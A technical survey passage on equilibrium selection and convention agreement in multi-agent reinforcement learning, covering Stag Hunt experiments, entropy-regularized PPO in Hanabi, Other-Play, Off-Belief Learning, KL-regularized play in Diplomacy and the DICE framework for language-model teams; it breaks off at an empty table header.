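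Shcherbinin and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient and Meta-MAPG from a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies in a Stag Hunt. Policy gradient reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the starting points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Meta-MAPG succeeded from every starting point where policy gradient had, and its additional successes lay along the boundary between the points where policy gradient had succeeded and those where it had failed. The researchers then tested each of Meta-MAPG's corrections separately across 100 seeds, in the Stag Hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

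| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With partner correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The partner correction accounts for essentially the whole gain. Larger updates do not explain it, since policy gradient still succeeded from only 27.2% of starting points when its steps were the same size as Meta-MAPG's. Strengthening the correction raised the share of successful starting points on the Stag Hunt grid to 62.8%.

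Like an entropy term, the correction moves the points where learning stops, so the agents may not end exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The proposed remedy is to reduce the correction to zero once the agents are near the desired equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, this preserved the gain, with agents reaching cooperation in 42.5% of 80 runs, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on. The guarantee holds only if the agents are already close enough to the equilibrium when the reduction begins.

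The results with neural networks are much weaker. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, agents with the partner correction had an average final return of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary independent PPO. But one of the 25 runs with the correction scored 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. The median was zero for every method. The tabular experiments show that an opponent-aware update can change which equilibrium agents reach, but there is little evidence yet that it does so at scale.

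### Assuming the partner will cooperate

Pareto Actor-Critic does not average over the partner's behavior. Each agent values an action by the most it could earn if its partners chose the best possible replies. Christianos and colleagues designed the method for no-conflict games, in which the outcome that is best for one agent is best for all. In their Stag Hunt, both hunters earn 4 if they both choose stag, and a hunter who chooses hare earns 3 if the other chooses stag and 2 otherwise. If the partner chooses at random, stag is worth 2 and hare 2.5. If the partner makes the best reply, stag is worth 4 and hare 3, so each agent learns to hunt stag whatever the other is currently doing.

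Pareto Actor-Critic reached the best equilibrium in all 21 two-action no-conflict games, the penalty game, and the Climbing game with two or three agents. It was the only tested method to succeed in all the larger matrix games. It also did best in two multi-step tasks that penalize agents for attempting a joint action alone. In one, two agents must collect food together for a reward of 1 and lose 0.6 for each failed attempt. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant that needs less computation scored well above zero. In the other, agents push a boulder together. Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training because it kept trying the risky joint action while the penalties still outweighed the rewards, but it later overtook the other methods.

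Relative overgeneralization should do the most damage under these conditions, so they test equilibrium selection more directly than most of the tasks used for HASAC. But the tasks are small, with five seeds each. Finding the best reply requires evaluating every combination of the partners' actions, which becomes impractical for large teams. The variant that requires less computation considers agents in pairs, and it failed in the three-agent Climbing game, where the best reward depends on all three. Optimism is also unsafe outside no-conflict games, because a partner may have no reason to choose the reply the agent assumes.

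The mood-based rule that Zhang and colleagues extended to Markov games does not require agents to have aligned interests, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite time. Pareto Actor-Critic learns within an ordinary training run, although there is no general proof that it will reach the best equilibrium.

An agent that assumes its partner is cooperative still doesn't know which of several equally good equilibria the partner will aim for. Christianos and colleagues also tested Friends Q-learning, which makes the same optimistic assumption but learns action values instead of a separate policy. It solved both Climbing games, each of which has a single best outcome. In the penalty game, which has two best equilibria, its agents sometimes aimed for the same one and received 10, and sometimes aimed for different ones and received −100.

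## Experiments on conventions: do independently trained agents agree?

Agents from separate training runs can fail to coordinate when first paired, as the optimistic agents sometimes did in the penalty game. Each run may have found a good equilibrium, but their conventions can be incompatible. Strong entropy regularization can lead separate runs to the same convention, and in the card game Hanabi it does so with almost no loss of reward. In other games, separate runs reach the same convention only when regularization is strong enough to make the agents play badly. Even agents that coordinate almost perfectly with each other can fail with partners trained by a different method.

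### Cross-play as a measurement

A team's own score does not reveal its convention. In the three-action game from the opening section (2 for matching on either risky action, −2 for a clash, 1 if either agent plays the safe third action), runs with opposite conventions differ only when their agents swap partners. For two joint policies π and π′, the cross-play return is

XP(π, π′) = ½ [J(π₁, π′₂) + J(π′₁, π₂)],

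where J is the expected return and the subscripts give the agent's seat in the game.

Pairing every run with every other run produces a matrix of these returns. If five runs use the first action and five use the second, it has two blocks of 2s and −2 everywhere else. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that earn high returns together, and identifies conventions from such a matrix. The sets can overlap, because an adaptive agent may be able to follow several conventions.

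Cross-play scores also tend to be higher when agents behave more similarly. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, paired 30 Hanabi agents from three algorithms in all 900 combinations. For each pairing, they measured how often the new partner would have made the same choice as the partner from training. The correlation of this frequency with the score ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the algorithm.

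A low cross-play score shows that conventions clash, but does not identify them. It can also be hard to estimate precisely. Four runs form six pairs, but each run appears in three of them, so one unusual run affects several results. Forkel and colleagues therefore recommend using each run in only one pair when calculating the standard error, which leaves at most two pairs from four runs. They kept the usual method for their main Hanabi results because a single run took more than 40 hours.

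### From two conventions to one

In the three-action game, one can calculate the temperature at which the two clashing conventions disappear. Suppose an agent's partner is slightly more likely to choose the first action than the second, by a probability difference of d. The first action's payoff is then 4d higher than the second's. If the agent plays each of these actions with probability of about p, its logit response favors the first by 4pd/τ. This preference grows from one response to the next if the temperature τ is below 4p and dies out if τ is above it. At the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) that treats the two actions alike, the threshold is a τ of about 1.10.

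At τ = 1, each agent ends up choosing one of the two risky actions 48% of the time, the other 11% and the safe third action 41%. Which risky action it favors depends on the run. At τ = 1.2, agents in every run end up choosing each risky action 28% of the time and the safe one 44%. Forkel and colleagues trained agents on this game with a basic policy-gradient algorithm, five times at each of six temperatures, and likewise found that the runs became compatible between τ = 1.0 and τ = 1.2.

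At τ = 1.2, the agents still often take risky actions by chance and earn only 0.69 on average. Greedification, which after training replaces the random policy with one that always takes its most probable action, raises this average to 1. At τ = 1, greedification would make the agents in each run always take that run's risky action. The training temperature therefore determines the convention, and greedification removes the remaining randomness.

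### Why a single policy remains

The general theorem covers decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), cooperative games in which agents share a reward and each may see only part of the situation. Forkel and colleagues consider games of finite length with finitely many states, actions and observations. Each agent stores a separate score for every action after every history it might observe, and a softmax converts these scores into action probabilities. The agents follow the exact policy gradient in continuous time, with a PPO-style entropy bonus.

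As the opening section noted, above some finite temperature, learning has only one resting point, a joint policy that it reaches from every start. This policy is symmetry-equivariant, meaning that it stays the same under every symmetry of the game. A symmetry is a relabeling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the first two actions in the three-action game. The policy therefore cannot favor one of two interchangeable actions.

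The proof first divides the learning equation by τ, which turns the reward into a small disturbance of size 1/τ. Without this disturbance, entropy pulls the agents to uniform random play and returns them to it after any small departure. By the implicit function theorem, a small enough disturbance shifts this resting point slightly and creates no others nearby.

Even if the agents start far away, entropy pulls extreme scores back with a force proportional to τ, while the effect of rewards is bounded. Every score therefore eventually enters a range around zero whose width is proportional to 1/τ. When τ is high enough, this range lies entirely inside the region with a single resting point. Relabeling the game turns any resting point into a resting point, so it must leave the only one unchanged, which makes that point symmetric.

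An earlier version of the paper also claimed that learning with finite steps and noisy gradient estimates would converge to this policy with probability one. Forkel and colleagues withdrew the claim after finding a mistake in the function they had used to measure progress toward the resting point, but they still conjecture that it is true. If such learning converges above the threshold, it must converge to the same policy. The theorem also does not cover neural networks or PPO's approximate updates, so whether agents agree in large games must be tested by experiment.

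### A bonus and an objective can have opposite effects

The theorem depends on PPO's form of the entropy bonus. The maximum-entropy objective also rewards randomness in later moves, so in games with more than one move it can instead encourage agents to break a symmetry.

Forkel and colleagues show this by adding a second round to the three-action game. Agents that earn a reward of 2 in the first round move to the second, where each chooses among ten dummy actions with zero reward. Under the maximum-entropy objective, choosing at random there gives each agent an entropy bonus of τ ln 10, or about 4.6τ in total. In the first round, the agents can get a total bonus of at most 2.2τ by acting randomly. They therefore do best to reach the second round reliably, which requires them to agree on one risky action.

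At very high temperatures, the objective has two best joint policies. In one, both agents choose the first action about 98% of the time, and in the other they choose the second action just as often. Raising τ strengthens the incentive to settle on one action. With PPO's bonus, the first-round choice gets no credit for later entropy, and the two conventions disappear at high temperature. HASAC, the maximum-entropy method from the previous section, optimizes the full objective, so the theorem does not guarantee that its runs will agree on tasks with several steps.

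### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25. Players cannot see their own cards, so they rely on hints, which use up a limited supply of tokens. A hint identifies every card of one color or one rank in a teammate's hand. If the team makes three wrong plays, the game ends and researchers usually score it as zero.

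Hints are scarce, so agents in self-play learn to give them extra meanings. Yu and colleagues give the example of a convention in which a hint about blue means that the partner should play its leftmost card. A partner trained in another run may take the same hint as advice about blue cards and play the wrong card.

Forkel and colleagues trained independent PPO agents at different entropy coefficients. These agents learn from their own observations without a central critic. The table gives their average scores after greedification.

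| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowers the self-play score by 0.03 points and raises the cross-play score by 9. The effect is larger in bigger teams because each player comes from a different run, and a single misunderstood hint can lose the game. The two-player cross-play score also exceeded the previous best of 24.30, which came from a more specialized algorithm.

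The researchers chose 0.05 from an initial sweep and then trained new runs at that value, so the result is not due to a lucky pick from the sweep. They used only four runs per setting, or five with five players. If one run in ten led to an incompatible convention, a sample of four would include no such run about two times in three. Agreement is therefore common at 0.05, but it may not be universal. The theorem does not give a value for the threshold, so the researchers could not have used it to predict that such a small coefficient would be enough.

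### What else determines agreement

How high the entropy coefficient must be depends on other training choices, such as the network architecture. Forkel and colleagues found that feedforward agents, which see only the latest observation, needed a much higher coefficient to become compatible than recurrent agents, which remember earlier ones. An agent that remembers little has to convey more with each hint, which encourages specialized conventions. Recurrent agents were almost perfectly compatible even with partners trained at a different coefficient, as long as both coefficients were high and close together.

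The setting λ, which controls how PPO estimates which actions were good, also matters. At low values, PPO relies heavily on a learned critic, and at values near 1 it relies mostly on the rewards that followed. An inaccurate critic may happen to assign a higher value to one of two equivalent conventions and push the agents toward it. The table shows results for two-player Hanabi at an entropy coefficient of 0.05.

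| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

At λ = 0.8, raising the entropy coefficient to 0.10 increased the cross-play score to 24.32. At λ = 1.0, the runs agreed perfectly but played poorly, probably because the reward estimates were too noisy to learn from. Equal self-play and cross-play scores are therefore evidence that runs are compatible, not that they play well.

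These experiments also show that cross-play scores can vary widely at low entropy. With λ = 0.9 and an entropy coefficient of 0.01, four runs reached a cross-play score of 22.78, but the main comparison reports 15.45 for the same settings. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 could therefore improve the score by anywhere from under 2 points to 9, depending on the runs or on details that differed between the experiments.

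In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen, the best coefficients were far larger. Cross-play after greedification kept improving in some kitchens up to a coefficient of 0.50, whereas earlier work on the game had used at most 0.1. At such high values, returns fell without greedification because the cooks made too many random moves, so a researcher who evaluated only policies without greedification would have rejected the settings that produced the most compatible agents.

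### When agreement comes too late

Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players secretly look at face-down cards and move them into groups of the same color. They have to infer what their partners know from their partners' moves. In Forkel and colleagues' Yokai experiments, the independently trained agents all agreed only once they played very poorly.

The game does have good policies that independently developed agents can share. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that could play the game with independently written partners. Each model could test its program in self-play for up to two hours. The table compares these programs with published results for trained agents in the nine-card game, where agents have perfect memory of what they have seen.

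| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| PPO with high entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

A moderately high coefficient more than doubled PPO's cross-play score without reducing its self-play score. This still left a gap of 3.4 points between the two, whereas the programs had almost no gap. Each model wrote its six programs in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, but from the same pretrained knowledge, which may have helped the programs agree. The comparison shows that agreement at a high score is possible in Yokai, but PPO does not find it when entropy is high enough to make every run agree.

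A smaller game shows how this can happen. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each with probability one half. She can send Bob one of two signals, "on" or "off", without penalty, reveal the pet to him for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. After a signal or a reveal, Bob can guess the pet, for a reward of 10 if he is right and -10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, for a reward of 1.

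In self-play, the best policy uses the signals as a code and earns 10. But there are two opposite codes, and two agents that use different ones lose 10. The best policy that favors neither code is for Alice to reveal the pet, which earns 7.

A slight shared preference for one code grows if τ is below about 8 and dies out above it. At τ = 8.1, Bob still chooses quite randomly. After a reveal, he names the right pet 71% of the time and the wrong one 6% of the time, and otherwise declines. His choices earn 6.7 on average. Revealing reduces the payoff by 3, which leaves Alice with 3.7, more than the 1 she would get for ending the game. After greedification, both agents are reliable and earn the full 7. Forkel and colleagues found this outcome in their trained agents at temperatures of 8.1 to 8.5.

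If the penalty for revealing is 8, revealing is still the best neutral policy, with a return of 2 when Bob is reliable. But removing the codes requires the same temperature as before, and at that temperature revealing is worth 6.7 − 8 = −1.3. Alice therefore learns to end the game, for a return of 1. Greedification cannot correct this mistake, because it picks the action that was best while Bob was still choosing randomly. Revealing is the best neutral policy at any penalty below 9, but above the threshold temperature Alice learns to prefer it only if the penalty is less than about 5.8.

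The same averaging over random partners that causes relative overgeneralization also causes a different failure in another game by Forkel and colleagues. Two agents earn 3 for matching on the first or second action, 2 for matching on the third and nothing otherwise. Agents that treat the first two actions alike do best by always choosing the third. Against a random partner, however, the first two actions are worth 1 each and the third only 0.67, so high-entropy agents rank the third last. After greedification, each run breaks a near-tie between the first two actions, so agents from different runs match about half the time and average 1.5 instead of 2.

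### Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning

Other methods aim at compatibility directly. Other-Play, introduced by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues in 2020, randomly relabels the game for each agent in every training episode. In the three-action game, an agent's first action may count as the second. Matching on a risky action then earns 0 on average, so the agents learn to choose the safe third action. In the signaling game with a reveal cost of 8, relabeling makes the codes worthless without making Bob unreliable, so revealing scores highest under the Other-Play objective.

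Other-Play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and it discourages only conventions that break them. In Hanabi, the symmetries are permutations of the colors. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an Other-Play agent that almost always uses rank hints to point out playable cards. This convention treats all colors alike, so shuffling colors does not discourage it.

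In Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, a level-1 agent treats its partner's past actions as if a reference policy, usually uniform random choice, had produced them. A randomly chosen hint conveys only its literal content, so the agent has no reason to read a code into it. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, and so on. Separate runs should learn compatible meanings because they all start from the same reference policy. The method needs access to the game's simulator to generate imagined situations, and training all the levels is slow.

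Cui and colleagues compare the two methods in two-player Hanabi. Color Bot is a trained agent that prefers color hints, and Clone Bot imitates moves from about 209,000 human games.

| Partner | Other-Play | Off-Belief Learning, level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | 24.14 | 24.10 |
| Another run of the same method | 21.77 | 23.76 |
| Color Bot | 4.05 | 21.78 |
| Clone Bot | 8.55 | 16.00 |

Off-Belief Learning and Other-Play are equally good in self-play and within 2 points of each other in cross-play, but Off-Belief Learning does far better with unfamiliar kinds of partners. Its agents rely mainly on information that the rules guarantee, while Other-Play's agents rely on a private convention that happens to respect the color symmetry.

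Cui and colleagues also suggest why randomness during training helps. The more random a partner's choices are, the less its actions reveal about what it knows, so an agent training with it has to rely more on literal information. This could explain part of the effect of a high entropy coefficient in Hanabi, although they studied partners whose policies kept changing during training, not entropy bonuses.

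Removing arbitrary conventions is not always enough for independently trained agents to coordinate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five without an agreed signal. If the cards are interchangeable, players who treat them all alike can only pick at random, and they match a fifth of the time. A higher entropy coefficient cannot improve on that. The researchers let each agent observe where its partner is directing its visual attention, so that the pair can settle on a card during the game. In the card game, a foraging task and one Overcooked kitchen, this gave higher cross-play scores than the methods they compared it with.

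### Other implementations

Most cross-play experiments pair runs of the same program that differ only in their random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results of such experiments carry over to different implementations of the same method. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, varying the network type, entropy coefficient, learning-rate schedule, weight initialization and other details, and trained each version eight times. They discarded 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 in self-play.

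Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between versions had no measurable effect on compatibility. This is reassuring about the usual test, but the evidence comes only from Other-Play in a single game, and every version used PPO. One team also wrote all the versions, so they probably differ less than versions by separate teams would. The result does not transfer directly to entropy regularization, where the network type and λ had large effects in Hanabi.

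Changing the learning algorithm can matter more. Yu and colleagues added Other-Play to three value-based algorithms for Hanabi, and cross-play scores between runs fell by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all three cases. Each drop was only about one to two standard errors, but none of the algorithms showed the benefit that other researchers had reported. Other-Play also has trouble in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game in which the cooks have different information. Chirra and colleagues reproduce results for six kitchens, in which its self-play returns were between 121 and 175 and its cross-play returns were between −11 and 62.

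All these tests assume that the agents face exactly the same game and know that they do. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that designers can rarely specify a real task so precisely. They instead train agents on a range of related games and give each agent only a noisy description of the current one.

### Partners who use human conventions

The hardest test is a partner whose conventions come from an entirely different source. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that a community of human players publishes and teaches. The table gives two-player scores. The last three rows are for programs written by a language model, programs the model wrote after reading a description of the human conventions, and a hybrid of such a program and PPO.

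| Method | Self-play | Same method, other run | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, original, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, PPO-based, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
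| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, with GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy raised PPO's cross-play score by almost 9 points but did not clearly improve its score with either kind of human-style partner. With three players, PPO agents scored 24.59 with agents from other PPO runs and 7.18 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The PPO agents had agreed on a convention that the bot did not share. Similarly, of the two versions of Off-Belief Learning, the one with the higher cross-play score did almost 5 points worse with the bots trained on human games.

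Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, identify some of the missing conventions. For every card played in a Hanabi game, they calculate the probability that the play would fail if the player knew only what the rules guarantee, then subtract the actual failure rate. The difference measures how much better players do than they would with that information alone, which usually indicates that players are inferring extra meaning from each other's actions.

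The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 Off-Belief Learning agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents and 26.2 for people. Much of the remaining gap between people and level-5 agents came from hints that lead a player to play a card the hint does not point out. After color hints of this kind, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than literal information would predict, compared with 14 points for the agents. People also made these plays about nine times as often as the agents did. The human games came from a community that teaches its conventions, so they do not represent casual players. General skill does not explain the human advantage, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52.

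Entropy regularization cannot give an agent a convention that its partners learned from a written guide. Reading the guide raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. But its program was weaker than the trained agents in self-play. The hybrid method therefore trains a high-entropy PPO agent with an added penalty for departing from such a program's choices. With GPT-6 Astra's program, the hybrid agent almost matched ordinary high-entropy PPO in self-play and cross-play, and it scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, compared with 4.41 for ordinary high-entropy PPO.

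## Regularizing toward a reference policy, and language-model agents

The hybrid Hanabi agent learned human conventions because its training penalized departures from a program that already followed them. An entropy bonus is the same kind of penalty, with uniform random play as the reference policy. Changing the reference policy can change which equilibrium remains as the temperature τ falls. In the Stag Hunt, a modest change leads both hunters to choose stag instead of hare. Developers of language models often use such a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, so the starting model's behavior may determine which conventions a team of models adopts.

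### The response to a reference policy

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference policy ρ is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)), summed over the actions a.

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that ρ rarely takes. A policy that always hunts stag has a divergence of 0.69 from a reference that hunts stag half the time, and 2.30 from one that hunts stag 10% of the time.

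The agent now maximizes Σ π(a) u(a) − τ KL(π‖ρ). The derivation of the logit response carries over, with ln π(a) − ln ρ(a) in place of ln π(a), and gives

π(a) = ρ(a) exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ ρ(b) exp(u(b)/τ), with the sum over all actions b.

Each action's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(payoff/τ). If ρ is uniform, this is the logit response.

Keeping the ordinary entropy bonus and adding τ ln ρ(a) to each action's payoff gives the same policy. The added term vanishes as τ goes to zero, so in the limit the reference creates no new equilibria and only affects which of the original ones the agents approach. The exception is when the reference gives an action zero probability, because the agent then never takes that action at any temperature.

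### The Stag Hunt with a shared reference

Suppose both hunters have a reference policy that hunts stag with probability r. At a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), both hunt stag with the same probability x, which satisfies

x/(1 − x) = r/(1 − r) · exp((2.5x − 1.5)/τ).

At infinite temperature, x equals r. At any finite temperature, x can equal r only if the exponent is zero, which requires r = 0.6. For any other r, the branch that starts at high temperature therefore cannot cross r. If r is below 0.6, hare has the higher expected payoff at the start, so the branch drops below r and ends at the only Nash equilibrium there, hare. If r is above 0.6, the branch rises above r and ends at stag. The table gives the probability of hunting stag along the branch.

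| Temperature τ | r = 0.5 | r = 0.55 | r = 0.65 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.527 | 0.669 | 0.932 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.467 | 0.709 | 0.956 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.886 | 0.984 |
| 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The two hunters do not need the same reference policy. If one hunter's reference is uniform, the branch still ends at stag as long as the other's reference puts more than about 70% probability on stag.

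A reference can also reverse the effect of raising the temperature. Raising it moved hunters from stag to hare when the reference was uniform. With r = 0.9, the QRE near hare disappears when τ exceeds about 0.287, so hunters playing hare move to stag and stay there when the temperature falls again.

The same argument applies to any symmetric game with two agents and two actions in which matching on either action is an equilibrium. The threshold is the probability of the first action in the mixed equilibrium. If two agents each earn 2 for matching on the first action, 1 for matching on the second and nothing otherwise, the threshold is one third. A uniform reference therefore leads to the better equilibrium, but a reference that picks the first action 20% of the time leads to the worse one.

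When the two actions are interchangeable, the threshold is one half, so a reference that picks the first action 51% of the time selects the first convention, and one that picks it 49% of the time selects the second. Separate training runs with the same reference would learn the same convention, while runs whose references favor different actions would learn incompatible ones. But when the preference is this slight, ordinary training noise could easily push a run to the other convention.

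Training often begins at the reference policy. Two hunters who begin at r = 0.65 learn to hunt stag with or without a penalty, so an experiment again needs to include unpenalized agents that start from the same policy, for comparison.

### Human play as the reference in Diplomacy

Researchers made this kind of comparison in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A player can order its units to support another player's attack or defense, so success depends on cooperation. In the no-press version, players cannot talk and must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

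Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL for this game in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They trained a network to imitate human players and used it as the reference, which they call the anchor policy. On each turn, piKL takes up to 30 likely actions for every player and searches for an equilibrium in which each player's payoff is reduced by τ times their policy's divergence from the anchor. This version of piKL applies the penalty while choosing a move, not while training a network by reinforcement learning.

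An agent that copies the anchor incurs no penalty, so at a best response the penalty cannot exceed the payoff gained by departing from the anchor. The divergence is therefore at most the range of possible payoffs divided by τ, and Jacob and colleagues prove a similar bound for the average policy in their search. The bound is loose. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, it permits a divergence of 10, enough for an agent to always choose an action that the anchor takes once in 22,000 turns.

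The experiments give better evidence that the agents stay close to human play. At τ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. At τ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, predicted only 29.1% of unit orders.

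Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought the penalty into training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learns from self-play in which a version of piKL chooses the moves. This version draws each player's temperature at random, so the agent plans for some players who follow human habits closely and others who mostly maximize their score. Diplodocus itself plays at a very low temperature.

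In the Stag Hunt, an agent built this way would hunt stag if people hunted stag 70% of the time, but would hunt hare if they hunted stag half the time. It would follow the existing convention even if everyone could do better under another one.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. One of the agents, BRBot, learned a best response to the imitation network. With seven players per game, an even share of the score is 14.3%. The tournament ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and adjusts for opponents and starting positions.

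| Agent | Score among AI agents | Score among people | Rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors in the human tournament are about 4 percentage points, too large to establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three picked a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

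Starting from human play may not be enough. Another agent, DNVI, began with networks that imitated human players, but its training had no penalty for departing from them. As it trained, DNVI became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and kept its predictions accurate. All the agents in this comparison used the same search method, so the difference came from how their networks were trained. Prediction accuracy measures conventions only indirectly, though, since an agent can match many human moves just because they are good moves.

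Cicero, a later agent that also negotiated in writing, used another version of piKL. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea to a language model in *DipLLM*. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, so their model chooses orders one unit at a time. They generated games with an older agent that imitates people, used piKL to compute the value of its actions, and fine-tuned the model toward the resulting policy.

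DipLLM outperformed Cicero in no-press Diplomacy with 1.5% as much training data, which Xu and colleagues estimated from reported computing use. The human reference shaped the policy that DipLLM learned to imitate. Their main comparison measures playing strength, not how well DipLLM preserved human conventions.

### Penalties toward the starting model

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize its divergence from the model they started with, usually to keep its text fluent and stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. If several models learn together, the penalty also works like the reference policy in the Stag Hunt. A habit from pretraining, such as listing options alphabetically, could determine which of several equally good conventions they adopt.

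*DICE*, the 2026 paper on teams of language models, instead starts from an entropy bonus. It argues that such teams are unreliable partly because nothing specifies which way they should coordinate. One model may divide a problem into parts while another expects a debate, and a small change in the prompt can switch the team between these approaches.

Its proposed solution is a heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every agent plays a logit response with a temperature that can depend on the agent and on what it has observed. The equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant L, which measures how strongly changes in the agents' policies can reinforce one another. If there were two equilibria, no agent could gain by moving from either one toward the other. But when every temperature exceeds L, the entropy terms outweigh any reinforcement, so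 at least one agent would gain by moving, which is a contradiction.

In a one-move, two-player zero-sum game, the reinforcing effects cancel and L is zero, which fits the earlier result that any positive temperature gives a unique QRE. *DICE* describes L = 0 as full cooperation, but its own test game is a counterexample. Two agents each earn 1 if they both choose one action, 0.7 if they both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Their interests are identical, but the game has three equilibria at low temperature, so L must be positive.

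In this game, a general bound guarantees a unique equilibrium above a temperature of 0.425, but the extra equilibria disappear once the temperature reaches about 0.261. The better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, and agents that start at random would find it without an entropy term. The game therefore shows that a high enough temperature leaves only one equilibrium but, unlike the Stag Hunt, does not test whether entropy helps agents avoid a poor one.

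The paper acknowledges that its uniqueness condition "can be conservative at LLM scale" and treats it mainly as a guide to design. Estimating L for a whole language model would require too much computation, so the paper checks the condition directly in a text version of Hanabi, where two models stay frozen and only a small network that controls them learns. The reported margin, the lowest temperature minus L, settles at 0.074. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's default lowest temperature of 0.01, because the estimate of L would have to be negative unless the Hanabi runs used other temperatures.

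### Two algorithms and their results

Both algorithms in *DICE* normally use one coordinator and three other models. The coordinator sends a message of at most 70 tokens, the three models propose answers without seeing one another's, and the coordinator combines the proposals.

DICE-PC keeps the language models fixed and trains a small network to learn the value of different settings for each model, such as how randomly it samples words and whether it may use tools. The network then chooses among these settings with a logit response. The equilibrium is therefore over the settings, which affect the models' reasoning only indirectly.

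DICE-FT trains small add-on weights for the language models. It uses a PPO-style update with an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness. It also rejects updates that take a model too far from its pretrained version, which serves as the reference policy.

On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than the best comparable methods that leave the models unchanged. DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than the best comparable team of fine-tuned models. Both comparisons use 4-billion-parameter models. DICE-FT scored 6.5 points higher than a fine-tuned debate team with 8-billion-parameter models.

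An additional experiment separates some of the causes of the DICE-PC gain. The table gives average scores on the same six benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | One attempt | Selection among several attempts |
|---|---|---|
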